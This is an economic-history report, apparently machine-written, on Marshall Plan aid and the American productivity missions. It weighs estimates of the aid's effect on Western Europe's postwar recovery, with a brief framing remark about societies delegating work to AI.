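# Marshall Plan aid and productivity missions: how far Europe's recovery depended on an outside economy, and what AI delegation would change

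## Western Europe in 1947 and the American economy

The Marshall Plan, officially the European Recovery Program, was an American aid programme that sent about $13 billion in goods and money to Western Europe between 1948 and 1951-52. George C. Marshall, the American Secretary of State, proposed it in a speech at Harvard University on 5 June 1947. Sixteen countries joined at the start, and West Germany became the seventeenth in 1949 (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2005). The United States also paid for European managers, engineers and workers to visit American factories, and continued to do so until 1958, well after the Marshall shipments had stopped.

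Most economists who have measured the Marshall Plan's direct effect call it modest, although the plan is popularly credited with rescuing Europe. Their main reason is that the aid was small, at about 2 to 2.5 percent of the recipients' national income a year. Europeans also had skills and institutions of their own that favoured recovery and helped them use the aid well. But Europe rebuilt alongside a large economy that was still working, and we can't observe how it would have recovered without one. There would be no such outside economy if every country had handed its work to AI systems at once and let its own people fall out of practice.

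### What the war destroyed and what it left

The war killed more than 40 million people in Europe, over half of them in the Soviet Union. West of the Soviet border, perhaps one person in twenty died. *The Marshall Plan* (De Long and Eichengreen, 1991) puts Western Europe's industrial production at 60 percent of its prewar level in 1946 and 70 percent in 1947.

The sixteen governments that answered Marshall's speech reported their industrial recovery in the Committee of European Economic Co-operation's *General Report* (1947). At the low point, industry in Belgium, France and the Netherlands produced 30 to 40 percent of its prewar output, and Italian industry only 20 percent. By the end of 1946, the first three had recovered to 85–95 percent and Italy to 60 percent. *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US* (Giorcelli, 2023) gives a much lower range, 29 to 37 percent of the 1938 level, in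 a passage about the end of the war. That range fits 1945 but would be badly wrong for 1947.

If De Long and Eichengreen's figure of 70 percent is wrong, it is probably too low. *The Marshall Plan*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the American Congress, puts industrial production at the end of 1951 at 35 percent above 1938 and 55 percent above 1947, which implies that 1947 production was already about 87 percent of the 1938 level. West Germany probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates. *Index der industriellen Produktion*, a table in the German statistical yearbook, puts West German output at 56 in 1948 against 107 in 1938, so any European average depends heavily on the weight given to Germany. Seventy percent is a cautious figure for the whole region and too low for several countries in it.

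Transport recovered fastest. About half the railways were unusable when the fighting stopped, according to Giorcelli, and the war had destroyed 300,000 of two million freight cars and damaged another 800,000. Yet in the last quarter of 1946 Western European railways loaded 97 percent as much freight as before the war, and in 1947 they carried a quarter more than before the war, measured by weight times distance. Allied generals had already learned during the bombing campaign that the enemy could relay track and rebuild bridges quickly. Water systems and the electrical grid also recovered quickly, though power stations sometimes lacked coal.

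The war had also left courts, property rights and bankruptcy law in place, along with people who had run businesses. In *The Marshall Plan*, a survey of the economic literature, Crafts (2011) stresses the quality of Europe's human capital and its long experience of market economies. Just before the war, these countries and western Germany together had produced slightly more coal, steel and chemicals than the United States, so their miners and engineers were restarting industries they already knew how to run.

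Europe was short of coal in the winter of 1946-47. According to a survey of the time, reproduced by the historical archive CVCE, the fuel shortage was the most significant factor in Europe's industrial recovery. In 1947 German mines were producing little more than half their prewar output, Dutch and Belgian mines a fifth less than theirs, and British mines a tenth less. Households needed coal for heating, which left industry short, and in February 1947 the shortage shut down perhaps a fifth of the British industry that ran on coal and electricity. Frost and a dry spring then ruined the harvest. Western Europe in 1946-47 had four-fifths of its 1938 food supply and over a tenth more people, so food per head was less than three-quarters of the prewar level. The food shortage was partly financial, because farmers who distrusted the currency and could find little to buy with it kept their grain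 for barter or ate it themselves.

In 1947 Europe was running out of the means to pay for the imports that kept production going. American officials wrote of an approaching breakdown in the exchange between town and country, but output was higher in 1947 than in 1946, according to De Long and Eichengreen's figures.

### The dollar gap

Before the war, income from foreign investments, shipping, banking and tourism had paid for nearly a quarter of what these countries bought from the rest of the world. Much of that income was now gone. Britain had sold almost its entire overseas portfolio to pay for wartime imports. Prices had also moved against Europe. A given volume of exports bought 32 percent fewer imports in 1947-48 than before the war, and the volume of exports was down by a tenth. Together, De Long and Eichengreen estimate, these losses cut Europe's capacity to import to 40 percent of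 what it had been in 1938.

The goods Western Europe most needed came from America. Fighting had devastated its old sources of food and timber in Eastern Europe, and South East Asia, which used to send it food and help it earn dollars, was itself short of food. The United States was the only large industrial economy in full working order, and it sold its goods for dollars. The result was the dollar gap, which Time magazine explained as the excess of Europe's imports from the dollar area over its exports to that area.

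Western European countries could not have closed the dollar gap by selling more to each other, because their currencies could not be freely exchanged. A French surplus with Italy, for example, did not help France pay for American wheat. Britain tried to lift its currency controls in 1947, but this set off a run on its reserves and the government gave up after six weeks, according to Ritschl's *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*.

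De Long and Eichengreen put Europe's imports at $11.2 billion a year in 1946-47 and its overall external deficit at $6.7 billion. Europe covered $1.8 billion of this deficit by running down its assets and the other $4.9 billion with American loans and grants. Other estimates of the deficit, which cover somewhat different years and transactions, reach $8 or $9 billion a year.

In principle, banks could have done this. American investors had lent more than $1 billion a year abroad in the decade after the First World War, mostly to Europe, and had done badly. The economist Seymour Harris calculated in 1948 that they had lost nearly half the value of their European investments. Eichengreen has since argued that Harris was too gloomy, because later settlements returned part of the money, but lenders in 1947 could not have known about those. They could see strong Communist parties in France and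 Italy, a British government nationalising industries, and a Germany facing new demands for reparations. Exchange controls added to the risk, since even a sound borrower might have been unable to convert francs or lire into dollars when the loan fell due. The Marshall Plan later offered American investors guarantees against this last risk, but those in force by June 1952 came to only $31.4 million.

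The American government was filling the gap well before 1948. The Congressional Research Service puts its aid to Europe between July 1945 and the end of 1947 at $11 billion, while Crafts puts it at $13 billion. Ritschl points out that the yearly amounts were larger than under the Marshall Plan. Europeans repaired their railways before any Marshall aid arrived, but they had other American aid while they did so. De Long and Eichengreen concede that this earlier aid may have speeded the repairs considerably, but they do not estimate by how much.

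### How the plan worked

In 1947 Marshall offered a commitment over several years, whereas earlier relief could have stopped at any time. He asked the Europeans to draw up a joint programme first. The Soviet Union refused to take part and kept its satellites out. Sixteen governments met in Paris on 12 July and reported in September that they expected a deficit with the dollar area of roughly $29 billion over four years. They asked the United States to cover $19 billion of it. President Truman's administration planned on about $17 billion, but Congress would vote money only a year at a time. The Economic Cooperation Act became law on 3 April 1948.

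The act created an American agency, the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), to approve and pay for the aid. Paul Hoffman, the president of the car maker Studebaker, headed the agency, which had a mission in each country and a regional office of 600 people in Paris. European governments set up the Organization for European Economic Cooperation, which recommended how to divide the aid among its members and worked to lower the trade barriers between them. The members argued a great deal over how to divide the aid.

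When France needed American cotton, its government requested a shipment, the ECA approved the request and paid in dollars, and the French buyer paid in francs. The francs stayed in France in a counterpart fund, a pool of local money that each government set aside to match the aid it received as grants and could spend only on purposes the ECA approved. Each dollar of aid therefore bought cotton that France had no dollars to buy and gave American officials a say in how an equal sum in francs was spent.

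Governments used the funds very differently. France put about 70 percent into production, especially power stations and mines, while Britain used 97 percent to pay down its national debt. Accounts differ on how much power the arrangement gave Washington. Vincent Auriol, the French president, recalled that in 1948 the Americans would not release the money until a new government promised to keep working towards a balanced budget. Crafts thinks such leverage was weak in France and Italy because the United States wanted their moderate governments to survive and could hardly withhold the money.

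The designers left the counterpart money in Europe because Germany had struggled after the First World War to turn marks into foreign currency for reparations, and because turning francs into dollars would have reopened the dollar gap the aid was meant to close. They made more than 90 percent of the aid a gift for the same reason, since loans would have had to be repaid in dollars.

Published totals for the programme differ mostly because they cover different dates. The ECA had $12.5 billion available from April 1948 to June 1951, and Crafts uses the same sum. The American government's total up to June 1952 is $13.3 billion. De Long and Eichengreen give nearly the same figure, $13.2 billion, but date it 1948 to 1951. The $17 billion figure is the administration's original forecast, which Congress never voted in full. Giorcelli's figure of $130 billion must be in recent prices, since the Congressional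 Research Service converts $13.3 billion into $143 billion in 2017 dollars.

### The United States as an outside reservoir

In this report, an "outside reservoir" is a separate, working economy that can supply a damaged one with goods, credit or know-how. The United States supplied postwar Europe with all three, in very unequal amounts.

Most of the aid arrived as goods for immediate use. Food made up half of it in the first year, and machinery and vehicles made up only 12 percent over the whole period. Europeans spent about 30 percent of their ECA dollars outside the United States, largely on sugar and nonferrous metals.

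Marshall Plan aid was credit only in a loose sense, since most of it was a gift, but like credit it let Europe import first and build up its exports later. American money also backed credit among European countries. In 1950 the United States put $350 million into the European Payments Union, a clearing system that let a country offset a deficit with one neighbour against a surplus with another, and borrow if it was temporarily short overall.

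Technical assistance, which paid for American experts in Europe and for Europeans to visit American plants, made up less than half of one percent of Marshall aid. Its main phase, the Productivity Program, came afterwards, but people often use "the Marshall Plan" to mean both.

| Years | Goods and dollars | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1945-47 | Relief, grants and loans, $11-13 billion | |
| 1948 to 1951-52 | Marshall Plan, about $13 billion | First experts and study tours; over 6,000 European visitors by the end of 1951 |
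| 1952-58 | Smaller sums, increasingly for defence | Productivity Program |

By 1949 average income per head in Britain, France and West Germany was almost back to its prewar level, and by 1951 it was more than 10 percent above it. Only 481 Europeans had gone to the United States for training by the end of 1949, so American instruction cannot have done much to restore output to its 1938 level. If it had a large effect, that effect must have come later, when European firms began to catch up with American productivity.

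Europe's need for American help should therefore be judged separately for each goal. Help may have been necessary to get through the winter of 1947 but unnecessary to restore prewar production a few years later, and the answer may differ again for catching up with American factories. For each goal, one has to ask whether Europeans could have reached it without drawing on the American economy, and whether the same help would have been enough where fewer people already knew how to do the work.

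## American goods and dollars: how much of the recovery they explain

For decades most writers gave the Marshall Plan much of the credit for Western Europe's recovery. The Dutch foreign minister from 1948 to 1952 called the plan "the only way in which we could have overcome our difficulties". According to the Marshall Foundation's *Analyzing the Marshall Plan* (2014), later research has left that claim open to question. Most economists find that the goods themselves had a modest effect. They disagree more about what the aid did indirectly, by helping governments end inflation, lift controls and trade with each other.

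### What the ships carried

Marshall aid was mainly food, fuel and materials. De Long and Eichengreen count 60 percent of the spending as food, feed, fertiliser, industrial materials and semi-finished goods, split evenly between farm products and industrial inputs. Another sixth was fuel, and a sixth was machinery, vehicles and sundry goods. The remaining 7 percent paid for American merchant ships, which cost more than their competitors. Capital goods, which add to output for years, made up between 12 percent of the aid, counting only machinery and vehicles, and a sixth, counting all the sundry goods as well.

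The mix of goods differed a good deal between countries. In Crafts's breakdown, food, feed and fertiliser made up 43 percent of West Germany's aid and machinery only 3 percent. France received 23 percent of its aid as fuel and 17 percent as machinery. Britain received more tobacco than machinery, and raw cotton made up a quarter of Italy's aid.

The aid was also small relative to the economies that received it. Even at its height, it could have paid for at most a fifth of their investment, according to *The Marshall Plan*, a statistical study of the programme's effects by Eichengreen and Uzan (1992). The table compares Crafts's aid figures with the growth of industrial output, calculated from the yearly indexes that Eichengreen and Uzan reproduce. Their own column of increases lists 269 percent for Austria and 312 percent for West Germany, but those figures are 1951 output as a percentage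 of 1947 output. The actual increases were 169 and 212 percent.

| Country | Aid 1948-51, $ million | Aid as % of GDP, yearly average | Rise in industrial output, 1947-51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2,826 | 1.8 | 32% |
| France | 2,445 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Italy | 1,316 | 2.3 | 54% |
| West Germany | 1,297 | 1.5 | 212% |
| Netherlands | 877 | 4.0 | 56% |
| Austria | 561 | 5.7 | 169% |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 547 | 2.2 | 35% (Belgium only) |
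| Denmark | 257 | 2.2 | 34% |
| Norway | 237 | 2.5 | 33% |
| Sweden | 119 | 0.4 | 21% |

Austria received the most aid for its size and grew fast, but West Germany received less than the average and grew faster. When Eichengreen and Uzan compared GDP growth with aid across countries, they found no statistically significant relationship. Growth did not speed up when the aid began, either. European industrial output rose by 15 percent between 1946 and 1947, by 16 percent the next year and by 14 percent the year after.

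Raw comparisons like these prove little on their own, because the Americans divided the aid according to each country's dollar deficit, so the countries in most trouble tended to get more. If the aid helped them catch up with luckier neighbours, its effect would be hard to see in the table.

### What the aid could add to investment

Growth accounting gives a rough ceiling on what this much aid could do through investment. The method splits the growth of output into parts:

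growth of output = α × growth of capital + β × growth of labour + growth of total factor productivity

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when the capital stock rises by 1 percent, and β is the same for labour. Total factor productivity is output that growth in labour and capital does not account for.

Crafts considers an average recipient whose aid came to 2 percent of GDP a year and raised investment by the same amount. If the country's capital stock was worth twice its GDP, the extra investment would enlarge that stock by 1 percent a year. With the conventional value of 0.35 for α, output would then grow 0.35 percentage points a year faster. Over four years, this would add about 1.4 percent to GDP, in a period when French industrial output rose by 39 percent.

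The figure could be much lower, because most of the aid was wheat, coal and cotton. If only the 12 percent that arrived as machinery and vehicles counted as investment, the same calculation would give 0.04 points. But a government that received free wheat could spend the dollars it saved on machine tools, so the cargo lists are a poor guide to what the aid paid for. Crafts places the effect between the two extremes.

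The economic historian Alan Milward had made a similar argument in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe, 1945-1951* (1984), which challenged older, more triumphant accounts. Milward held that recovery was well under way before 1948, that Europeans had by then largely rebuilt what the war had destroyed, and that they would have recovered at much the same pace without the aid. He also argued that the United States could not remake Europe as it wanted.

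The output figures mostly support Milward on timing. By the last quarter of 1946, European industry had reached 83 percent of its 1938 level, and outside Germany it produced 14 percent more in 1947 than in 1946, despite the winter. But the quarterly figures show that the recovery stalled for parts of 1947 and 1948, and World Bank staff wrote at the time that 1947 had brought no further progress. Eichengreen and Uzan find that assessment too gloomy. De Long and Eichengreen think Milward overstated his case, mainly because he gave too little weight to policy.

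Crafts's example assumes that all the aid went into investment. Eichengreen and Uzan estimated the share by comparing recipients while holding other influences on investment constant. Aid worth 2 percent of national income raised investment by about 0.7 percent of national income in the following year, or about 36 cents for each dollar of aid. The extra investment in turn raised growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Crafts's summary of their work misprints the 36 cents as "0.36 cents", but his table has the right figure.

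This nearly matches the ceiling of 0.35 points, but partly by coincidence. Eichengreen and Uzan found about a third as much extra investment as Crafts assumes, but in their estimate each extra dollar of capital adds about 43 cents a year to output, compared with about 18 cents in his example. A return that high is believable in a damaged economy, where one new part may restart a whole machine, but it probably couldn't last once the repairs were finished.

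Heavy investment didn't guarantee fast growth. Norway saved and invested about a third of its national income, more than any other country in the study. Its government held food rations so low that a town dweller got less than a pound of meat a month. Much of the money went into replacing the merchant fleet, nearly half of which was sunk in the war, and into hydroelectric dams that took years to pay off. Norway grew no faster than its neighbours, and Eichengreen and Uzan had to treat it as a special case.

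The estimates also depend on how economists set up the equations. De Long and Eichengreen start from aid of 3 percent of output and conclude that it added half a percentage point to yearly growth, which left national incomes about 2 percent higher after 1951 than they would have been without it. Eichengreen and Uzan also built a model that combined the effects of aid on investment, imports and public spending. Removing the aid from this model lowered GDP by an average of less than 0.1 percent in the two years after the plan began. The direct effect through investment was therefore between almost nothing and about 2 percent of national income by the end of the plan.

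Public works added little to this total. European governments were short of money, with British, French and Italian budget deficits approaching 10 percent of national income in 1946, but they had done the most urgent repairs early. In the British zone of Germany, only 1,000 of 13,000 kilometres of railway track were usable when the war ended, and 12,000 were back in use by June 1946. Eichengreen and Uzan found no sign that countries that received more Marshall aid spent more on public services and works.

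### The coal test

Growth accounting leaves out shortages. A steelworks without coal produces nothing, however much capital it has, so in principle a small amount of imported fuel could have kept a lot of industry running. De Long and Eichengreen tested this for coal, which they regard as the most severe bottleneck of the time.

Western Europe burned 460 million tons of hard coal in 1938 and mined only 400 million in 1948. Over the life of the Marshall Plan, about 7 percent of the coal it used came from the United States. De Long and Eichengreen then make two deliberately harsh assumptions. Half of national output came from industries that burned coal, and those industries used it in fixed proportions, so that 7 percent less coal meant 7 percent less output. The loss for the whole economy is then:

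0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035

That is 3.5 percent of output. De Long and Eichengreen report it as no more than 3 percent, but Eichengreen and Uzan repeat the calculation and also get 3.5 percent.

This simple version ignores knock-on effects. Less coal means less steel, which means fewer machines and railway wagons. Economists trace these effects with an input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other. Italy is a demanding case because it imported three-quarters of its coal in 1950, and American observers called coal its major bottleneck. American aid officials had drawn up a 16-sector table of the Italian economy for that year.

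De Long and Eichengreen estimated how much output Italy would have lost without the $72 million worth of coal it imported during the plan. They assumed that no industry could use less coal per unit of output, and that idled workers and machines stayed idle. They then scaled down demand until the remaining coal was enough. Industry would have lost 6.8 percent of a year's production and transport 7.3 percent, while agriculture and services would have lost nothing. Since industry and transport made up less than half of the economy, national product would have fallen by 3.2 percent of one year's output.

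The two figures cover different periods, although the paper treats the second as confirming the first. The first is a 3.5 percent reduction in output throughout the plan. The second is the total loss from all the coal Italy imported during the plan, as a share of a single year's output. Spread over the whole plan, the Italian loss would be about 1 percent a year.

De Long and Eichengreen say both numbers are overestimates, because real firms could have saved fuel or switched to another kind. Governments could also have imported fewer consumer goods and spent the dollars on coal. They think that if markets were working, all the shortages together would probably have caused smaller losses than the one they calculate for coal alone.

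### What these bounds leave out

All of these calculations begin in 1948, so they leave out the $11 to $13 billion that the United States had already sent. De Long and Eichengreen accept that shortages may have mattered a great deal in the first years of recovery.

Europe's need for aid seems to have eased considerably by 1950, judging by the payments figures in Eichengreen and Uzan. In 1947 Europe had an overseas deficit of $8.8 billion, covered mostly through loans, and it also gave up $1.7 billion in gold and $0.8 billion in dollar balances. The deficit fell to $5.1 billion in 1948, $3.7 billion in 1949 and $1.9 billion in 1950. American grants in 1950 came to $2.7 billion, more than the deficit, and Europeans added $1.7 billion in gold to their reserves that year. A dollar of aid probably kept more factories running in 1946 or 1947 than in 1950, so a small effect from the later aid doesn't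 show that the earlier aid also had a small effect.

Averages can also hide inputs that cost little but halt production when they run out, because a calculation based on each input's share of the economy gives them almost no weight. Eichengreen and Uzan repeat the story of a bicycle maker that could not buy ball bearings from any country willing to take its kroner. (They call the firm Dutch, but the currency suggests it was Danish.) The firm's president appealed to his government, which had $1,200 worth of bearings flown in from the United States, and the factory stayed open.

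A government without Marshall aid could still have found $1,200 if someone had noticed the need and had the power to act. Eichengreen and Uzan compare the case with a Soviet sock factory in 1991. A ministry had bought the factory fifty Italian machines for about $15,000 each, but they stood idle much of the time because it lacked needles that cost a few cents in the West. According to the plant manager, the ministry said it did not have enough hard currency to buy the needles. The 3 percent bound holds only if prices or officials direct scarce dollars to critical inputs like the bearings and needles. Some historians think American cotton was one such input in West Germany.

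Cutting consumer imports would also have been harder than it sounds, because much of what governments would have cut was food. United Nations experts estimated in 1946 that 140 million Europeans received fewer than 2,000 calories a day and another 100 million fewer than 1,500, when a physically active man needs at least 3,200. Paul Hoffman of the ECA told American senators that in some cases the most important recovery item was "a little more food to get a little more work out of people". Food for workers such as coal miners was also an input to industry, and the coal test leaves it out.

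A larger limit is that none of these methods estimates what Europe would have lost with no outside economy to trade with. Growth accounting and the regressions remove the aid but keep America as a supplier and a customer. Without the grants, Europeans could still have bought American cotton with whatever dollars their exports earned. Even the coal test, which gives a result of about 3 percent, removes only American coal and leaves American wheat, oil and machine parts on the market.

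### Roads and railways in Italy

When comparing countries, it is hard to separate the effect of the aid from their other differences. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2023), in *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development*, compared provinces within Italy instead. They collected records of all 14,912 reconstruction projects the Marshall Plan paid for there and matched them with data on farms, firms and workers before and after the war.

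They class 74 percent of Italy's aid as grants to the government for public works, while Crafts's breakdown includes cotton, food and fuel. The two accounts probably describe the same aid at different stages. American dollars bought the cotton, and the lire that Italians paid for it went into a counterpart fund that could finance roads.

Simply comparing well-funded and poorly funded provinces would mislead if officials had sent more money to places that were going to prosper anyway. Bianchi and Giorcelli therefore used the bombing of 1944 and 1945, which raised a province's grants without reflecting its prospects. Until Italy surrendered in September 1943, Allied aircraft had mostly attacked industry in populous areas. Afterwards they supported the armies advancing north, and bombed railways, roads and German troops wherever the front happened to be. Of 22 measures of the prewar economy,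 16 were significantly related to the earlier bombing and only one, the number of tractors, to the later bombing.

Provinces hit harder by this later bombing had more damage and received more money. An extra 1,681 tons of explosives, one standard deviation (a typical difference between provinces), was associated with 21 percent more damage and 22 percent more in grants. This made it possible to compare provinces whose grants differed because of the path of the war.

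The better-funded provinces did better after 1952. For each extra 1,681 tons, wheat and corn production rose by 10 percent of its prewar average, grapes by 19 percent and wine by 23 percent. Production of fruit that spoils quickly rose threefold with more reconstruction money, while production of nuts, which keep for a long time, did not change significantly. This pattern fits the paper's explanation that better roads and railways let farmers reach distant markets in time. The number of farm workers fell by 21 percent more in these provinces as people moved into the growing industrial and service sector, and the use of tractors rose fourfold.

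Heavily bombed provinces gained partly because they had so little left to restore. The most heavily bombed fifth of provinces spent 80 percent of their grants on new works, such as a second railway track or extra road lanes. The least bombed fifth spent 2 percent on new works and the rest on rebuilding what had been there before.

The method fails if the bombing affected later growth other than through the grants. Bianchi and Giorcelli argue that any such effect would have appeared soon after the raids, whereas the provinces diverged only when the first projects were complete, nearly ten years after the first raids. This is a good answer to concerns about the bombing itself, but a weaker one to the possibility that other programmes or private investment in the 1950s may have favoured the same provinces.

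The provincial gains also cannot be added up to give a gain for Italy, because the study measures how much better a well-funded province did than others in its region and excludes whatever affected them all. If farmers beside a new railway took customers from farmers without one, part of the gain in one province was a loss in another. Large differences between provinces are therefore compatible with the small effects that economists find for whole countries.

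Bianchi and Giorcelli do dispute one of De Long and Eichengreen's claims, that Europeans had finished most repairs before the plan began. They say that Italy had barely started on its roads and railways. American surveys in 1947 and 1949 classed 77 percent of Italian roads and 44 percent of its railways as unusable, although a stretch could count as unusable just because bombs had cut it off from the rest of the network. Italy may well have lagged behind its neighbours. But by the index that Eichengreen and Uzan reproduce, its industry was already back to 93 percent of its 1938 output in 1947, which would have been hard to achieve without any repairs.

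### Inflation, controls and American conditions

De Long and Eichengreen believe that the aid mattered more than their direct estimates suggest, and so do Eichengreen and Uzan. Eichengreen and Uzan report that countries that received a lot of Marshall aid recovered significantly faster than other industrial countries, but that investment, imports and public spending explain very little of the difference. They attribute the rest to better economic policy. That is a reasonable guess, but there could be other causes, and the charts in their study plot only sixteen countries.

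Their argument starts from the hoarding of 1947. Governments held prices down while printing money to cover their deficits, so farmers held back grain and manufacturers held back stocks. Some German firms paid workers partly in the goods they made, to give the workers something to barter. On this view, Europe had more goods than its shops had on sale, and governments could bring them out by freeing prices and balancing their budgets.

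Every group stood to lose something from such a programme. Consumers would pay more for food, workers would have to accept lower wages than they wanted, and taxpayers would owe more. De Long and Eichengreen suppose that these groups' combined claims exceeded the country's output by 5 to 7.5 percent. Aid of 2.5 percent of output, though small relative to the whole economy, would then cover between a third and a half of the excess.

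Each side in such a quarrel may hold out, hoping the other will give way first, while inflation continues. Economists call this a war of attrition. Aid can bring a settlement forward by lightening the burden on whichever side concedes first, which Crafts identifies as the Left in France and Italy. Donato Menichella, the governor of Italy's central bank, credited American aid with Italy's stabilisation, though he meant the smaller interim aid of late 1947 and the prospect of Marshall aid. Western Europe also ended its inflation sooner than it had after the First World War. Crafts finds the theory plausible but hard to prove, and the evidence supports little more than that.

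American officials also asked for policies in return, and each recipient signed an agreement to balance its budget, stabilise its currency at a realistic exchange rate and reduce barriers to trade. Sometimes the Americans intervened in specific spending decisions. They removed timber from Britain's aid when the government began to build public housing, and held back counterpart funds in West Germany until the state railway cut its spending to match its income.

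It is less clear how far the United States could push a large ally. De Long and Eichengreen say that it pressed Britain's Labour government to delay and reduce its nationalisation of industry, but Crafts cites research that found no serious attempt to dissuade the government. Britain went on to nationalise industry on a large scale, so any pressure had little effect.

De Long and Eichengreen use Argentina to show what Europe might have become without this influence. In 1950 Argentina was still as rich as the large countries of continental Europe. Juan Perón's government had raised urban wages, held down the prices it paid to farmers and rationed imports. Farmers produced less and city dwellers ate more, so by the early 1950s the real value of Argentine exports was only 60 percent of its depressed level in the late 1930s. The country could no longer afford foreign machinery, and by 1960 its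 income per head was less than two-thirds that of France or West Germany.

Europe in 1947 shared many of Argentina's conditions, including militant urban workers, economic nationalism and governments used to wartime controls. Argentina's experience shows that a rich country could take this path, but not that Europe would have taken it without American aid. De Long and Eichengreen accept that many Europeans wanted a market economy anyway, and conclude that the Marshall Plan "at most tipped the balance".

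They also point out that growth was fastest in West Germany, where American influence was strongest, and slowest in Britain, where it was weakest. This is weak evidence, because West Germany had far more lost output to recover. In 1947 its industry was producing about a third of its prewar output, while British industry was already producing more than it had before the war.

They add that the aid may have helped unions and employers start cooperating, an effect they call vital but difficult to quantify. In the 1950s many European unions held back their wage claims, employers invested their profits, and both sides gained from the growth that followed. Each side would do its part only if it expected the other to do the same. Crafts notes that Sweden had similar arrangements that owed nothing to the Marshall Plan. In Italy, a large supply of underemployed labour kept wages down without any such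 bargain.

### The European Payments Union

The European Payments Union of 1950 is the strongest candidate for a large indirect effect of American aid. Before it, each pair of countries had to keep its trade roughly in balance. Suppose Italy wanted $100 million of French goods and France wanted only $60 million of Italian goods. France had no use for surplus lire, so trade would settle at about $60 million in each direction. Under the union, France could sell the full $100 million and use the surplus to pay for Belgian steel. American money backed the credit for countries that ran an overall deficit with the other members.

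Trade within Europe grew quickly. According to the magazine The American Interest (2018), European governments had abolished three-quarters of the import quotas they had promised to remove by 1951, and trade among them at the end of that year was almost double that of 1947. Part of this growth was recovery from a very low point, and much of it came before the union existed, so later growth is better evidence of the union's effect. When the union closed in 1958, trade within Europe was 2.3 times its 1950 level. Crafts cites a finding that the union had a large positive effect on trade, based on a statistical model that predicts how much pairs of countries should trade from features such as their size and distance.

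The union also brought West Germany back as a supplier of machinery to its neighbours, which had bought much of their equipment from Germany before the war. They could now buy these machines with European money instead of dollars. The American contribution was small compared with the trade that followed, nearly all of it in goods that Europeans made and sold to each other.

Crafts reports an estimate that the benefit of European economic integration was nearly 20 percent of income by the mid-1970s, more than ten times the upper limit from his growth-accounting example. He thinks integration was perhaps the plan's most important long-term effect on productivity. But the estimate covers everything that integrated European economies over a quarter of a century, including the later common market, so only part of the benefit is attributable to the Marshall Plan.

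The size of that part depends on what Europeans would have done otherwise. The Americans had wanted a customs union and freely exchangeable currencies, and the payments union was a compromise that owed much to British and French objections. By the early 1950s, most countries apart from West Germany could have begun to free their trade without the payments union, because exchange rates had adjusted and the dollar gap was closing.

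Spain, which was outside both the Marshall Plan and the union, waited until 1959 to free its trade. From then until the mid-1970s, its income per head grew almost one percentage point a year faster than it otherwise would have. Countries left out of the plan could therefore still gain from trade, but Spain started about ten years late and with help from the International Monetary Fund.

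## How the productivity missions worked

The planners of Marshall aid assumed that new investment would soon raise European factories to American levels of productivity. American surveys of those factories suggested otherwise and led to visits to American plants. These visits had several names, including productivity missions, study tours and productivity teams.

### The factory surveys

The surveys came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Its staff visited more than 3,000 American factories a year and recorded in detail the hours of work that went into each product, as Wasser and Dolfman explain in *BLS and the Marshall Plan* (2005). In May 1948 the Bureau sent James Silberman, its chief of productivity and technology development, to England and France with a colleague. They visited 35 English factories and 16 French ones in six weeks. Later studies brought the total to more than 200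 factories, in five countries according to Giorcelli and six according to Wasser and Dolfman.

In Europe, the Bureau's staff found methods that had been common in the United States in the 1920s. Many European engineers did not know about standardised parts, power hand tools, efficient ways of moving materials around a plant, or time-and-motion study, in which an observer times each movement in a job to find a quicker way of doing it. Europe was at least as advanced as the United States in science and technical theory but had fallen behind in applying them to production.

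Silberman concluded that poor management held output back more than war damage did. When Europeans blamed the war, he replied that they had been far behind before it. The economist Laszlo Rostas estimated that an American factory worker produced more than twice as much as a British one in 1935-39. In 1949 Ewan Clague, head of the Bureau, put American productivity at more than three times that of Belgium and France.

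Bombing cannot explain a gap that existed before the war, but bad management need not be the only other cause. European factories made small quantities for small, protected national markets, and many American methods are worthwhile only at large volumes. In a 1991 interview published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, Silberman himself recalled that American companies' own plants in England and France also used technology about thirty years out of date. This is awkward for his view, because those plants could have asked head office for American know-how. If they were just as backward as their neighbours, ignorance was probably not the whole problem, and the missions would work better as European markets opened to each other.

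Silberman told Paul Hoffman, the head of the ECA, that American aid to England and France was being wasted on rebuilding old technology. He proposed bringing over thousands of people, enough to reach every factory with fifty or more workers. The British government resisted at first, but the French invited him back to survey more plants. Silberman was recalling this more than forty years later, and he misremembered Hoffman, who had run Studebaker, as the former head of a Chrysler operation in England.

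In a memo of December 1948, Sol Ozer, a labour adviser to the ECA, argued for sending a few thousand able French managers and production staff to see American factories similar to their own. He thought they would spur each other on after they got home, whereas a few American experts sent to France might make some changes but would leave the basic situation as it was.

### A tour, step by step

A typical team had 15 to 20 members from different plants in one narrowly defined industry. Many teams came from a single country and included more than managers, although Giorcelli describes them as managers from several countries. Silberman had wanted workers, managers, researchers and marketing staff to travel together. About three years into the Marshall Plan, some 700 French specialists had visited the United States in about 60 teams, or roughly 12 per team.

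Many tours began with about a week of orientation, when members got to know each other and learned some basic English. Members of French teams also visited each other's factories before they left, usually for the first time. French firms guarded their production methods closely, and Silberman had found that managers would not visit other French plants or let visitors into their own.

The tour lasted four to six weeks. In a typical week the team spent three days in factories and three days travelling and writing, with one day off. A project manager, a secretary and an interpreter went with them.

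The organisers looked for American plants whose products could sell in Europe, and whose scale and standard of management a European firm could reach within ten years. A manager with fifty workers would have found little to copy in a giant car plant. The host companies showed their current machines and methods, although some withheld their latest developments.

After the tour, the team wrote a technical report on what it had seen, including plant layout, workflow, the output of each workstation, machine idle time and product design. Members added photographs, blueprints, statistics and sometimes training films. The reports then went to other plants in the industry, so firms that had sent nobody could also use them.

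American experts continued to visit the participating firms for up to three years. Silberman's plan also provided for engineers in Washington to comment on European blueprints, and for shipments of American products that Europeans could take apart to see how to simplify their own designs. Firms could borrow at favourable rates to buy advanced American machines that were not on sale in Europe. In the drinks industry, for example, an American machine could wash and sterilise 200 bottles a minute, while European machines took three minutes to wash 50 and did not sterilise them.

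### The method and the organisations behind it

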